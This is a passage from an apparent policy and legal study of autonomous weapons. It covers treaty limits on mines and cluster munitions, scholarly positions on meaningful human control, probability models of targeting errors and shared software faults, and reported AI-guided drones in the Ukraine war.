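This requires a lot of target recognition. An acoustic signature may identify a type of submarine without identifying its owner. The Soviet Union sold submarines to India, which belonged to neither Cold War alliance, so a mine set to attack a Soviet type might have attacked an Indian crew. A mine also cannot determine from a signature whether the war is over. The same leniency would be much more dangerous if applied to a mine in shallow water full of merchant ships than it was for CAPTOR in deep water.

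### Timers for land mines

The CCW's amended mines protocol of 1996 sets numerical limits on how long some land mines may keep working. Its strictest timing rules cover anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter from a distance. At least 90 per cent of these mines must destroy themselves within 30 days. Each must also have a back-up that deactivates it, such as a battery that runs down, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works after 120 days.

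If the two mechanisms fail independently, the back-up can fail in at most one mine in 100, because 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. An army that scatters 10,000 mines could leave up to 1,000 live after a month and up to ten after four months.

Anti-personnel mines that soldiers lay by hand do not need these timers if the army fences, marks and monitors the area. The protocol therefore allows control of the area in place of a time limit. It is weaker on scattered anti-vehicle mines, which need a self-destruction or self-neutralisation mechanism only "to the extent feasible". Governments could also delay complying with the timing rules for up to nine years for mines they had already made.

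Most governments soon decided this was not enough and agreed in 1997 to ban anti-personnel mines altogether. The United States, Russia and China never joined that ban, and Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have left it because of the threat from Russia. But the idea of a timer has lasted, and the ICRC uses almost the same formula in its proposals for autonomous weapons. Under these proposals, if nobody can intervene, the weapon needs a mechanism to destroy or neutralise itself and a back-up that deactivates it when it no longer serves its purpose.

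### The cluster-munition exemption

The Convention on Cluster Munitions of 2008 bans weapons that scatter small explosive munitions, because they strike a wide area and leave unexploded munitions behind. But it exempts a weapon that meets all of these conditions:

- It contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
- Each submunition weighs more than four kilograms.
- Each one's design enables it to detect and engage a single target object.
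- Each one has an electronic self-destruction mechanism and an electronic self-deactivating feature.

The CBU-105 carries 40 small munitions that search for individual vehicles. It has some of these features, but the number of munitions alone disqualifies it. Two artillery shells, the German SMArt 155 and the Franco-Swedish BONUS, qualify with two target-sensing submunitions each. Nobody can call back the submunitions of any of these weapons after firing, so the ability to abort does not explain why the shells are permitted and the bomb is prohibited.

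The number of submunitions matters partly because each one could be left live on the ground. If each has a 1 per cent chance of neither exploding nor deactivating, a shell with two leaves at least one live munition behind about 2 per cent of the time. For a bomb with 40, the chance is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or 33 per cent. More submunitions also mean more separate choices of target that nobody checks.

The convention has had limited effect on the CBU-105 because neither the United States, which made the bomb, nor Saudi Arabia has joined. In 2015 Human Rights Watch reported that the Saudi-led coalition had used CBU-105s near villages in Yemen, and that some of the munitions had not worked as intended. The convention did not bind either country, so this use did not breach it, but Article 57 still applied as customary law.

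### Timers or a duty to cancel?

None of these treaties restricts a weapon because its user cannot stop it. Governments objected to weapons that stayed dangerous for too long or struck too indiscriminately, so they limited how long the weapons worked, how many there were and what could set them off. The table compares these rules with the treatment of the weapons discussed earlier.

| Weapon | How long it can act without its user | Specific treaty limit |
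| --- | --- | --- |
| Drifting contact mine | Indefinitely, without a timer | Harmless within an hour of losing control |
| Torpedo | Usually minutes | Harmless after a miss |
| Scattered anti-personnel mine | Years, without a timer | At most 10% live after 30 days, 0.1% after 120 |
| Submunition in an exempt shell | Seconds | Fewer than ten, single target, self-destruction and self-deactivation |
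| Javelin or Harpoon | Seconds to about six minutes | None |
| Harpy anti-radar drone | 2.5 hours, or up to nine for a newer version | None |

An ordinary fire-and-forget missile would easily pass the one-hour test because it hits something or comes down within minutes. The treaties therefore offer little reason to restrict it. The Harpy, however, would need a shorter flight or some way for its user to keep control.

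A required shutoff timer is a better model for legal limits on newer weapons than the duty to cancel an attack. Inspectors can test whether a weapon switches itself off, but outsiders rarely know what an attacker could see or do during a flight. A timer also works when the enemy is jamming communications. The duty to cancel covers attacks with every kind of weapon and binds states that reject specific treaties, but it requires least of users who know little about what their weapon is doing and cannot stop it.

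A timer does not stop a weapon from hitting the wrong target while it is active. The cluster-munition exemption is more complete, because it also limits the number of munitions and requires each one to aim at a single object, but it does not require that object to be military. A submunition that could not tell a tank from a bus might still qualify, and the people firing it would have to make sure there were no civilian vehicles in the area.

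## Who cites fire-and-forget missiles as a precedent, and for what conclusion?

None of the treaties on mines, torpedoes and cluster munitions settles whether a person must be able to stop a weapon after launch, so people who argue about autonomous weapons often appeal to what militaries already do. They usually cite fire-and-forget missiles alongside mines and air defences, and they reach different conclusions because they disagree about what made these weapons acceptable.

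### The case for permission

Work makes a broad claim, which comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

- American weapons have finished attacks by themselves since 1943, safely and reliably.
- A person decided to begin each of those attacks and was responsible for the result.
- Supervising every later step would be impractical, and nobody requires it even for unguided weapons.
- Therefore, once a person has deliberately decided on a lawful attack, the weapon may complete it without further supervision.

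Work uses the CBU-105 as an example of why it is impractical to have people approve or stop each attack. Its 40 small munitions attack within seconds of their release, so this would take 40 operators, each watching one munition. He also warns that if every such weapon needed an off switch, commanders might go back to unguided weapons, which are less accurate and could harm more civilians.

Work's conclusion covers more weapons than his evidence does. Under his principles, the deliberate human decision can be a decision to activate an autonomous weapon, which then chooses the target. But most of the combat experience he cites comes from weapons whose users had already chosen a target or a group of targets. Of his autonomous examples, the anti-ship Tomahawk and LOCAAS were never used in combat, and Patriot shot down friendly aircraft in combat. He also says that autonomous weapons carry a higher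 risk of attacking the wrong thing.

Scharre and Horowitz use existing weapons for a more limited purpose, to argue about how autonomous weapons should be defined. People who worry about autonomous weapons mostly worry about future ones, so Scharre and Horowitz think a definition that covers large numbers of existing weapons is "almost certainly wrong". They also object to judging future weapons against an "idealized version of human control" that has little to do with war. Machines already track, rank and home in on targets, and time shots. At least 30 countries have defensive systems that can fire by themselves under human supervision, because an incoming attack may leave too little time for a person to respond.

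This argument is about definitions, with the legal and moral questions explicitly left for later. But a treaty that used such a definition would exempt most existing weapons, including any that should be limited.

In *A Human-Centric Framework*, a US Army War College monograph, Deveraux (2026) argues that people always control autonomous weapons, because people design them, give them missions and decide when and where to use them. Deveraux concludes that the Pentagon "must not fixate on what an operator can or cannot do" once a weapon has been activated. Instead, the monograph says, the Pentagon should make clear what it expects of people, including that operators be certified, that a commander have the authority to release the weapon, and that limits be set on targets, area and time. It should also investigate when a weapon attacks something nobody intended it to attack.

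Deveraux's precedents begin with homing munitions. In 2003, American artillery in Iraq fired SADARM shells, each of which released two submunitions. Each submunition scanned a circle about 150 metres across and fired down at a vehicle it detected. The shells destroyed nearly 50 vehicles. Deveraux takes this as evidence that the US military will give up some control over the end of an attack in an area full of enemies. He then discusses LOCAAS, air defences and mines before turning to imagined future missions. In one, drones watch an enemy supply road and may attack whenever they detect three or more vehicles, and the people who sent them might not know that a strike had happened.

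A SADARM submunition searched about 0.02 square kilometres, roughly 1/9,000 of the area Work gives for LOCAAS. Its users fired it at enemy vehicles they believed were in that area. The drones' users would be assuming that any convoy on the road is an enemy one, but three lorries could be carrying food to a hospital. Saying that people are always in control doesn't solve this problem, because people also control a land mine in that sense. Deveraux cites the acceptance of mines to support his argument, but most governments have since banned anti-personnel mines.

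Deveraux and Work also explain the fate of weapons like LOCAAS differently. Work presents the decision not to field LOCAAS as evidence that the Pentagon will give up a weapon it considers too risky. Deveraux accepts that risk played a part but also blames high costs and simple recognition software, and he thinks AI and cheap drones have since made such weapons more attractive. If he is right, some of the restraint that Work credits to good judgment was due to cost and may not last.

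### Drawing the line at the choice of target

Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, accept ordinary fire-and-forget missiles but object to their more autonomous successors. They give three reasons for keeping people in control: a person may catch a weapon's mistakes, courts need someone to hold responsible for war crimes, and a machine should not decide who lives or dies.

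They sort weapons into five levels, from level one, where a person selects the target and starts the attack, to level five, where the weapon does both without further human involvement. Their default rule requires a person to choose the target but allows software to suggest candidates. Any exception would need international agreement.

Most fire-and-forget missiles belong at the first level, because a person selected the target. A salvo of missiles that divide up a particular line of tanks also belongs there, because the order to destroy that line is so specific that the person who gave it can fairly be said to have chosen the targets. A Brimstone missile searching a "kill box" for armoured vehicles does not, because the missile selects the targets, although its user has to believe the box contains valid ones or the missile will be wasted. Amoroso and Tamburrini call this a borderline case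 with a "missing link" between the person's decision and the target. They point out that Britain's rules of engagement kept this version of Brimstone out of Afghanistan, so even the militaries that own such weapons do not always accept them.

The ability to abort has surprisingly little effect on this ranking. A missile that nobody can stop is at the level with the most human control, while an air defence system whose crew can veto its shots is at the second lowest. Yet one reason for human control was to catch a weapon's mistakes, and nobody can do that while the missile is in the air. Amoroso and Tamburrini could reply that a short flight to a chosen target leaves few mistakes to catch. If so, flight time matters too. The five levels do not measure it, although the rules for exceptions treat loitering as a reason for stricter control.

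The British group Article 36, which introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, argued in 2014 that law and practice already contain an expectation of human control over when, where and how weapons are used, and over their effects (quoted in DiNapoli 2026, *The End of the Loop*). A fire-and-forget missile fits this expectation well, since its user knows roughly when and where it will strike. But the group's list of requirements, as DiNapoli gives it, also includes "a potential for timely intervention", which most of these missiles lack, so on a strict reading they would be examples of too little control.

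DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, compares four definitions of meaningful human control and finds that three require an ability to intervene. He rejects this requirement as "at odds with state practice". His evidence is that militaries already use some autonomous weapons and at least 30 countries have defensive systems with autonomous or semi-autonomous functions. But Scharre and Horowitz, who counted the 30 countries, describe these systems as human-supervised, and a supervisor can shut one down, even if too late to prevent the first bad shot. Fire-and-forget missiles, which DiNapoli does not discuss, would support his point better.

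DiNapoli still wants the Pentagon to adopt meaningful human control as its standard. He defines it as a person's ability to understand a system and shape its outcomes. People can exercise this control when they design and test a system, operate it, or supervise it, and less control at one stage calls for more at another. He compares this to a father in a park who lets his own child walk ahead because he has taught her to stop at the road, but keeps a closer hold on a neighbour's child.

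A Javelin would probably meet this standard, because the Army has tested it and the gunner picks the tank. A weapon that picks its own targets might meet it too. DiNapoli argues that when the American C-RAM gun fires at incoming shells by itself, the judgment comes from the engineers who programmed it, and that this can be enough. He therefore wants a limit, but not one based on whether a person or the weapon picks the target.

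One of his own examples suggests that testing alone is not enough. An autonomous drone follows enemy fighters through a town and attacks them on a street with some civilians nearby. The attack is lawful, but one block later there would have been no civilians, and a person might have waited. Testing whether the drone obeys the law would not reveal this problem.

The four positions lead to different answers about an unsupervised drone that hunts for vehicles in a set area:

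| | What makes human control sufficient | Is the hunting drone acceptable? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Work | A deliberate decision to begin a lawful attack | Yes, within authorised limits |
| Deveraux | Training, authority and limits set before activation | Yes, if commanders meet those requirements |
| DiNapoli | An ability to understand and shape outcomes | Possibly, with enough testing |
| Amoroso and Tamburrini | A person's choice of target | No, unless the area and time are extremely small |

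### Precedents that nobody debated

Ingvild Bode, Hendrik Huelss and Tom Watts study how military practice changes what people regard as normal. Bode and Huelss argued in 2018 that standards for using force come from what militaries do with their weapons as well as from negotiations. Bode and Watts applied this idea to air defences in *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021).

Their argument starts from the gradual transfer of tasks to machines, which has left operators supervising systems they once controlled. The operator's remaining job is small but extremely difficult, because it involves judging a complex system's output in very little time. Specialists recognised the problem, and militaries changed some of their tactics but did not fundamentally reconsider adding more automation. Over decades, this reduced role came to seem appropriate. Diplomats who assume that air defences are under meaningful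 control may therefore write a weak standard into a treaty without realising it.

The evidence is a catalogue of the automated and autonomous features of 28 air defence systems from around the world, and four case studies of failures. Three cover airliners shot down over the Persian Gulf in 1988, Ukraine in 2014 and Iran in 2020. The fourth covers the Patriot's attacks on friendly aircraft.

Work also discusses the 1988 case in which the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on it. He blames the ship's overloaded commanders and thinks better automation might have prevented the attack. Bode and Watts attribute it to people and machines working badly together. These explanations are compatible, since a crew can be overloaded partly because of the tasks its machines leave to it. But case studies of failures cannot establish how often operators stopped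 a bad shot, so they are better evidence that supervision can become meaningless than that it usually does.

For their 2023 study of loitering munitions, Bode and Watts catalogued weapons from ten countries. They chose weapons from both established and newer manufacturers, including some that had seen combat and some that never entered service. They left out Iranian drones, partly because there was too little information about their autonomous functions. Each entry lists a weapon's range, sensors, targets and history, and what its makers claim about autonomous attack and human control. Bode and Watts preferred material from manufacturers and defence ministries, then used news reports, other catalogues and social media. Native speakers helped with the Chinese and Russian sources.

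They list 12 of the 24 weapons as mainly for use against people or unarmoured vehicles, nine against armour and three against radars. They found references to AI for only two of them, the Russian Lancet-3 and the Turkish Kargu-2. Their case studies of Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine raise concerns about attacks on people and the use of these weapons in populated areas. They conclude that longer ranges and flight times have made it harder to predict where, when and against whom the weapons will use force.

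The catalogue is useful for showing what manufacturers offer, but it cannot measure a decline in human control. Its weapons are not a random sample, and Bode and Watts acknowledge that they cannot tell whether militaries use the autonomous functions. They also warn that companies may exaggerate autonomy to customers and play it down to the UN. If the advertised ability to call off an attack works, it gives operators a means of control that Harpoon users lack.

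The history of fire-and-forget missiles partly fits this warning, since losing the ability to abort an attack after launch seems to have become normal without much debate. But Britain added a laser seeker to Brimstone, which shows that a military can reverse a practice when it has reason to reconsider it.

### Is the missile a precedent in law?

Military practice can create customary international law, but the Statute of the International Court of Justice requires a general practice that states accept as law. This means that many states must follow the practice because they believe the law requires or allows it.

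Armed forces all over the world have used homing missiles for decades, so the practice is easy to establish. It is harder to show that states believe the practice is lawful, because governments have said so little about aborts. In its 2018 conclusions on customary law, the UN's International Law Commission said that states' failure to object to a practice over time can be evidence that they accept it as lawful, provided they were able to react and the circumstances called for a reaction.

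States knew about these missiles and could have reacted to them, but it is much less clear that they had reason to. Like a shell, the missile could not be recalled after launch, and it was more accurate. The delegates who wrote the 1907 rules on torpedoes do not seem to have discussed recall. Even the reported dispute over the *Jag Vivek* was about where the ship had been, not about whether the Navy should have been able to stop the missile.

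The best opposing argument relies on the legal reviews that the 1977 protocol requires. A government that reviewed a missile and then bought it presumably believed the missile was lawful. But governments rarely publish these reviews, and a reviewer who never thought about aborts would have reached the same result. Governments' silence is therefore evidence that they believe fire-and-forget missiles are lawful, but poor evidence that they believe the law never requires an abort.

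This hardly matters for the missile itself. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice observed that a weapon is illegal because of a prohibition, not a lack of authorisation, so a government does not have to prove a customary right to use a Javelin. State practice also helps interpret the duty to cancel an attack, since a treaty's members can show by their conduct that they agree on what it means. Members of the protocol kept buying these missiles after joining it, which makes it very hard to argue that the duty bans them.

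None of this establishes a right to let weapons choose their own targets, and the refusals don't establish a ban. In the same 1996 opinion, the court declined to infer a ban on nuclear weapons from their non-use since 1945, because states disagreed about whether that restraint reflected a legal duty. Britain's rules of engagement for Brimstone may likewise have reflected policy or politics rather than a legal duty.

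Once governments started discussing human control directly, they disagreed. In 2018, Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed negotiating a binding agreement on meaningful human control. The United States has repeatedly rejected that standard, and Russia argued in 2024 that such concepts have no general relation to law. The states in the CCW agreed in 2019 that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, but both Work and his critics can accept that principle.

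### Is it a good analogy?

A practice that isn't law can still be a useful precedent if the new case resembles the old one in the respects that matter. Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, examined this kind of reasoning in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Limits of Analogy* (2018). She accepts that analogies help lawyers apply existing law to new technology, but argues that every familiar comparison misrepresents autonomous weapons in some legally important way. Treating them as ordinary weapons understates their capacity for independent action, while comparing them to soldiers, child soldiers or animals overstates it. She thinks governments need to write new law where no analogy fits well enough.

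The missile is a comparison of the first kind, and its strength as a precedent depends on the conclusion. It is a good counterexample to the claim that every weapon must have a way to abort, because one acceptable weapon without one refutes that claim. It is much weaker support for letting a weapon choose its target, because the missile's user normally makes that choice, which may be one of the reasons people found the missile acceptable.

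People who would draw the line at the choice of target also face a problem, because many cases fall between a person choosing the target and the weapon choosing it. A Javelin gunner picks one tank. A CBU-105's user picks a group of vehicles, a Brimstone's user may pick an area that probably contains some, and Deveraux's commander picks a road. Each case closely resembles the one before it, so someone who reasons only from the nearest precedent could start by accepting the Javelin and, in small steps, come to accept Deveraux's case.

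## When is the decision to attack made in a weapon that picks its own target and moment?

Deveraux's commander picks a road, and hours later drones may attack a convoy that nobody knew about when the drones took off. The commander chose the road, but it is harder to say when anyone decided to attack that convoy. This question doesn't arise with a Javelin, because the gunner sees a tank and fires, and the missile hits that tank a few seconds later.

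When a drone searches for its own targets, the last human decision is usually to activate it. The drone attacks later, when its software gives an object a high enough score. Which objects score highly depends on choices other people made earlier, sometimes months before the mission and far from the war.

### One mission, step by step

Suppose an army wants to destroy mobile rocket launchers in a farming district. It has a drone with a camera and a learned targeting system, which means that developers trained the software on labelled pictures instead of writing rules for what a launcher looks like. The drone will search the district for up to an hour and crash into the first launcher it finds. Several people affect what it hits:

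| Step | Who decides | What that person can know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Collecting training pictures | Developers | What the pictures show, but not where the army will use the drone |
| Approving a version of the model | Testers and officials | How often that version was wrong in tests |
| Setting the target profile and threshold | Developers or technical staff | How many launchers and how many harmless vehicles each setting accepted in tests |
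| Setting the area and time limit | Commander | Recent intelligence about the district |
| Activation | Commander or operator | The latest reports, but not what the drone will meet |
| Search and strike | Nobody | Nothing until afterwards, unless the drone has a datalink |
| New orders or new software | Commander or developers | Whatever information came back from earlier flights |

During training, developers show the model thousands of pictures and adjust its internal settings until its answers match the labels. Nobody writes down the resulting rule, and it may depend on something unintended, such as the snow in most of the launcher pictures. ARI, an American advocacy group that wants Congress to regulate these weapons, contrasts this with systems like the Patriot, whose engineers wrote the rules and can trace why a given input produced a given output. The Patriot still made mistakes in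 2003, but traceable rules make it easier to find out why such mistakes happened.

Each round of training produces a new version of the model, which may behave differently from the last. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026), a study for the Washington think tank CSIS, describes Mushtra-E, a Russian product that automates retraining. It takes pictures from a unit's own drones, retrains the model on them and loads the new version onto the drones. One configuration is for units in the field. Retraining near the front helps a model keep up with new camouflage, but the drones may then fly with a version that testers have not approved.

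The model scores how well each object the camera picks up matches the target profile, say between 0 and 1. A score of 0.9 means a 90 per cent chance that the object is a launcher only if somebody has checked that nine in ten objects with that score turn out to be launchers. Somebody also has to set the threshold above which the drone attacks. With a lower threshold, the drone attacks more launchers but also more farm lorries. The threshold therefore determines how many wrong attacks the army will accept for each launcher it destroys, and the commander may never see it.

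By the time the weapon is activated, the relevant knowledge is split between people who may never have met. The developers know the pictures used to train it and the commander knows the district where it will operate, but neither knows both. A Javelin gunner needs to know less and can see most of it through the sight.

If the drone has a datalink, a person or software can send it to another area during the flight. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that assigns targets to fleets of drones should count as an autonomous weapon once it can choose and attack targets without an operator stepping in. If such software redirected the drone, no person would have chosen even the area.

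### Choosing a target and choosing a rule

The user of a fire-and-forget missile picks a target x at time 0. If the flight takes time T, the missile attacks x at time T. Unlike the user of a weapon that picks its own target and moment, this user knows both x and, roughly, T before firing.

The drone's user instead picks a rule at time 0. The rule consists of a model that gives each object x a score s(x), a threshold c, a search area and a time limit L. During the search, the drone comes across objects x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, at times t₁, t₂, t₃. It attacks object xₙ at time tₙ, where n is the smallest number for which

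s(xₙ) ≥ c and tₙ ≤ L.

If no object meets both conditions, the weapon does not attack. At time 0, nobody knows n, xₙ or tₙ, and quite possibly nobody involved has ever seen xₙ.

In one sense, the decision to attack was complete at time 0, because everything afterwards followed from the rule and from whatever was on the road. Work's argument relies on this sense. In another sense, nobody ever decided to attack that vehicle, which is why Amoroso and Tamburrini object.

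The change also affects what counts as a mistake. If a missile fired at a particular ship hits anything else, that is a mistake, even if it hits another enemy ship. A weapon that follows a rule has no particular intended target, so a mistake can only mean hitting the wrong kind of thing. Suppose a bus scores 0.93 against a threshold of 0.9 and a drone attacks it. The drone has worked as its users set it to, so an investigator would have to look for the error in the training pictures, the threshold or the choice of district.

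A missile that locks on after launch also applies a threshold, but only after its user has picked a particular aircraft or ship.

An attack on a chosen target can also become, during the flight, an attack on anything that fits a target profile. Just Security describes a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks that reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. The brigade chose a specific target group, as the US autonomy directive requires for a semi-autonomous weapon, but that group no longer exists. If the drones start looking for single tanks, they are applying a target profile to an area. Tanks moving at 10 metres per second for 20 minutes could be anywhere in an area of about 450 square kilometres, and some of the tanks there may never have belonged to the formation.

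### How mistakes add up

A drone that searches for an hour examines many more objects than a missile that flies for fifteen seconds, and it could mistake any harmless one for a target. Suppose that the model wrongly accepts each harmless object with probability p = 0.001, and that its errors are independent. The chance of at least one wrong acceptance among n harmless objects is then 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, as with the LOCAAS munition.

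| Harmless objects examined | Chance of at least one wrong acceptance |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 693 | 50% |
| 2,000 | 86% |

An error rate of one in 1,000 is excellent for a weapon that examines ten objects, but a weapon that examines 2,000 would need a rate of about one in 39,000 to keep the chance of a mistake at 5 per cent. To be reasonably confident that a model's error rate is no higher than that, testers would need to show it about 117,000 harmless objects without a single wrong acceptance. This is because a model with a true error rate of p gets through N harmless test objects without a mistake with probability of about exp(−pN), which falls to 5 per cent when pN is about 3. The test objects would also have to resemble the ones in the district where the drone will fly.

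The table overstates the risk in one respect. A drone that destroys itself can attack only once, so if it finds a real launcher early, it will not be around to attack a lorry later. How often that happens depends on how common launchers are. Let q be the share of launchers among the objects the drone meets, and h the chance that it recognises one. If it keeps searching until it attacks something, the chance that it attacks the wrong thing is

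(1 − q)p / ((1 − q)p + qh).

With the same software and threshold, the share of attacks that are mistakes depends on how common launchers are among the objects in the district. If h = 0.9, about 5 per cent of attacks are mistakes when there is one launcher for every 50 objects, and 53 per cent are mistakes when there is one for every 1,000. If the launchers left the district last night, every attack is a mistake.

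The commander's intelligence about the district therefore matters at least as much as a better model. A short time limit also helps, since a drone that has found nothing after 20 minutes is more likely to be searching an area without launchers.

### Recognition in unfamiliar conditions

So far p has stayed at 0.001, but an error rate measured in tests applies only to conditions like those of the tests. In ARI's example, a model trained on overhead pictures of Houston would do badly over Russia or Germany because the landscape is different. The model might be wrong there and still produce scores well above the threshold.

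Engineers call such a change a distribution shift. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) distinguishes several kinds. In a covariate shift, the inputs look different, for instance because the light or contrast has changed. Snow on a launcher would be another example. In a label shift, the mix of objects changes, but each kind of object looks the same as before. The launchers' overnight departure was a label shift, which is why the drone went from being right 95 per cent of the time to always being wrong.

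A recent test gives some idea of how poorly image recognition can work in new settings. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested eight families of publicly available image-recognition models on military footage that no outsider could have used for training. Drones filmed some of it in France, and ground cameras filmed the rest in Norway, partly in snow. The footage showed people, civilian cars and military vehicles, including T-72 tanks, some of them small in the picture or half hidden by trees.

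The researchers measured average precision, a score from 0 to 100 per cent that is higher when a model finds more objects and raises fewer false alarms. The best model came close to 30 per cent. They then retrained all the models on drone footage of Chinese cities, which improved results on the pictures taken from the air but worsened results on those taken from the ground.

These figures are not error rates for weapons, because the models had learned from civilian pictures, whereas an arms manufacturer would use military ones. The test was also easier than a real mission in one important way: tanks and cars counted as a single class, "vehicle", so no model had to tell them apart. The test still supports the view that good recognition in one setting does not automatically carry over to another, and that an update that helps in one place can make recognition worse elsewhere. Liezenga and colleagues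 conclude that training on military pictures is still crucial.

*Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) discusses search-and-rescue drones and considers monitoring a model after deployment to detect when conditions have changed. That is harder with an attack drone that has no link and blows itself up, because its users may learn that it reached the district and exploded, but not what its camera recorded. A detector on board could cancel the attack when the pictures look too unfamiliar, much as Storm Shadow's image check can. But this detector would also need a threshold, and a strict one would make many drones turn back on a foggy day.

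### One model in many drones

Unfamiliar conditions affect every drone that runs the same model, so the assumption of independent errors is usually too generous.

Suppose 100 drones search a district and each examines 20 harmless vehicles, for a total of 2,000. If each examination has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of mistaking the vehicle for a target, there is an 86 per cent chance that at least one drone attacks the wrong thing. On average, two drones will do so, and the chance that ten or more will is about one in 30,000.

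Now suppose that the model's only error is to mistake every crop sprayer for a rocket launcher. In one district out of every 100, a tenth of the vehicles are sprayers. The other 99 districts have no sprayers and therefore no mistaken attacks, so the average error rate is still 0.1 per cent. In the district with sprayers, each drone has an 88 per cent chance of meeting at least one among its 20 vehicles, so about 88 of the 100 drones attack farmers.

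Shared errors thus make a mission without mistakes more likely, but they also make a disaster far more likely. They are easy to miss in testing, because a model tested in five or ten districts would probably pass with a perfect record. They also defeat the safeguard of requiring two drones to agree before either attacks. That safeguard would cut the error rate from one in 1,000 to one in a million if errors were independent, but two drones with the same model would both mistake the same sprayer for a launcher.

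Soldiers can also all make the same mistake, for instance after the same wrong briefing. But a gunner who sees a burning tractor can warn the others by radio, while drones without a link will keep attacking until they run out of targets or time. There seem to be no public figures on how often weapons with the same software make the same mistakes, so the crop sprayer example only illustrates what an average error rate can conceal.

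Having large numbers of drones can also make an attacker less concerned about mistakes. A Ukrainian study of Russian weapons, AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* ("Russia's autonomous long-range weapons"), argues that even if the software is wrong 25 per cent of the time, the number of cheap drones makes up for the errors. This may be true for an attacker who counts only wasted drones, but for people on the ground, more drones mean more wrong attacks.

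### Weapons in use by late 2026

Most AI-equipped drones in the war in Ukraine do not choose their own targets. A few weapons reportedly do, but the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

| Weapon | Who or what picks the target | Who or what picks the moment | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard Molniya, a cheap Russian attack drone | Pilot | Pilot | In mass use |
| Quadcopters in Operation Spiderweb | Pilot | Pilot | Published accounts of the operation |
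| Harpy | Weapon | Weapon | Well-known design, but autonomous use is unconfirmed |
| Kargu-2 in Libya | Disputed | Disputed | UN panel's report, which the manufacturer disputes |
| Ukrainian test drones, 2024 | Weapon | Weapon | One industry figure's account, without video |
| V2U, a Russian attack drone | Weapon, reportedly | Weapon, reportedly | Recovered drones, from which analysts infer the rest |
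| Molniya with a more powerful computer, 2026 | Planners chose a gas station, software chose the part to hit | Weapon, near the end of a planned flight | Wreckage of similar drones and Ukrainian accounts of the software |

The standard Molniya is a small drone made of foam and plywood. Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 of the Molniya-2 model in September 2025 alone. According to Bondar, the pilot locks onto a target through the drone's camera, and the software then follows it for the last part of the flight, even if jamming cuts the link. The software follows a moving shape that stands out from the background. It does not recognise tanks or lorries, so it presumably could not tell if it had slipped from one vehicle to another. In its last seconds, a Molniya is a fire-and-forget weapon that locks on before the pilot gives up control.

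Before that, people are heavily involved. CSIS counts three to six people behind a typical strike by one piloted drone and calls such a drone "nothing like a fire-and-forget weapon". But their choice may rely partly on software. CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War* describes add-on modules whose chip analyses the video on the drone before the pilot sees it. A pilot who marks a vehicle that the software has already picked out has still chosen it, but may not have examined it closely.

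Manufacturers can claim more than the evidence supports. ZALA Aero said its Lancet drone had hit a fast Ukrainian naval drone, and reports on the Lancet's upgrades describe software that is decisive at the end of an attack. But Ukrainian specialists who looked at the footage told CSIS that the flight path looked more like that of a drone steered by a person to the end.

In Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, Ukraine attacked airfields deep inside Russia with quadcopters. Just Security reports that operators selected the final targets on their screens, but that the drones also had software that could recognise and rank targets and adjust course after losing the signal. As far as is known, people picked the targets, and the software was a backup in case the link failed.

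Software can also choose the moment without choosing the place. Firstpost's *In a first, Ukraine's 3 AI drones decide when and how*, which cites the Wall Street Journal, reports that three Ukrainian drones flew to a Russian position at night and coordinated with one another to choose when to strike. This is a modest step beyond a fire-and-forget missile if their users had picked the position and the drones did not wait long enough for someone else to arrive.

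The Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, can choose both its target and when to attack without a learned model. It searches for radar signals rather than shapes in an image. Few harmless things transmit like an air defence radar, so it might mistake few objects for targets, even in a search lasting hours. Bode and Watts note that it is unclear whether anyone has ever used the Harpy in its autonomous mode.

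The Kargu-2 case is well known, but it is weak evidence of an autonomous attack. The UN panel's phrase about drones "programmed to attack" without a data connection describes how the drones were set up, and doesn't identify a strike in which a Kargu-2 found and hit somebody by itself. The manufacturer, STM, says that a human operator is meant to carry out the drone's strike missions in full. STM has an interest in denying autonomous use, but even if its account of the design is accurate, users may have operated the drone differently.

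In June 2026, a senior figure in the Ukrainian defence industry made a more direct claim in an interview with New Scientist. Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) summarises the interview, in which he described a test two years earlier, reportedly near the town of Chasiv Yar, with drones set to destroy anything in a given area. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers* gives his name as Kokhanovskyy and quotes him as saying that the drones had no connection and sent no video, and that "everything it sees will be killed". Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) treats the report as unconfirmed, and it may be hard to confirm because drones that send nothing back leave little to check. If the account is right, the threshold hardly mattered,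 because the people who drew the boundary of the area had in effect chosen everyone inside it.

### V2U and the strike on Zaporizhzhia

Russia's V2U is the best-documented candidate for a learned weapon that picks its own target and moment. It can fly about 40 to 60 kilometres with a warhead of up to 3 kilograms. *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025) quotes Ukrainian military intelligence as saying that it can "autonomously search for and select targets". Other sources were more cautious at the time. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025), for example, described the drone as a significant step "if these reports are true".

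The physical evidence has improved since then. V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 contained modems for the mobile phone network, so an operator could have been in contact with them. Those it intercepted that October and November had no modem or other means of communication, but they had a camera and an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer powerful enough to run image recognition.

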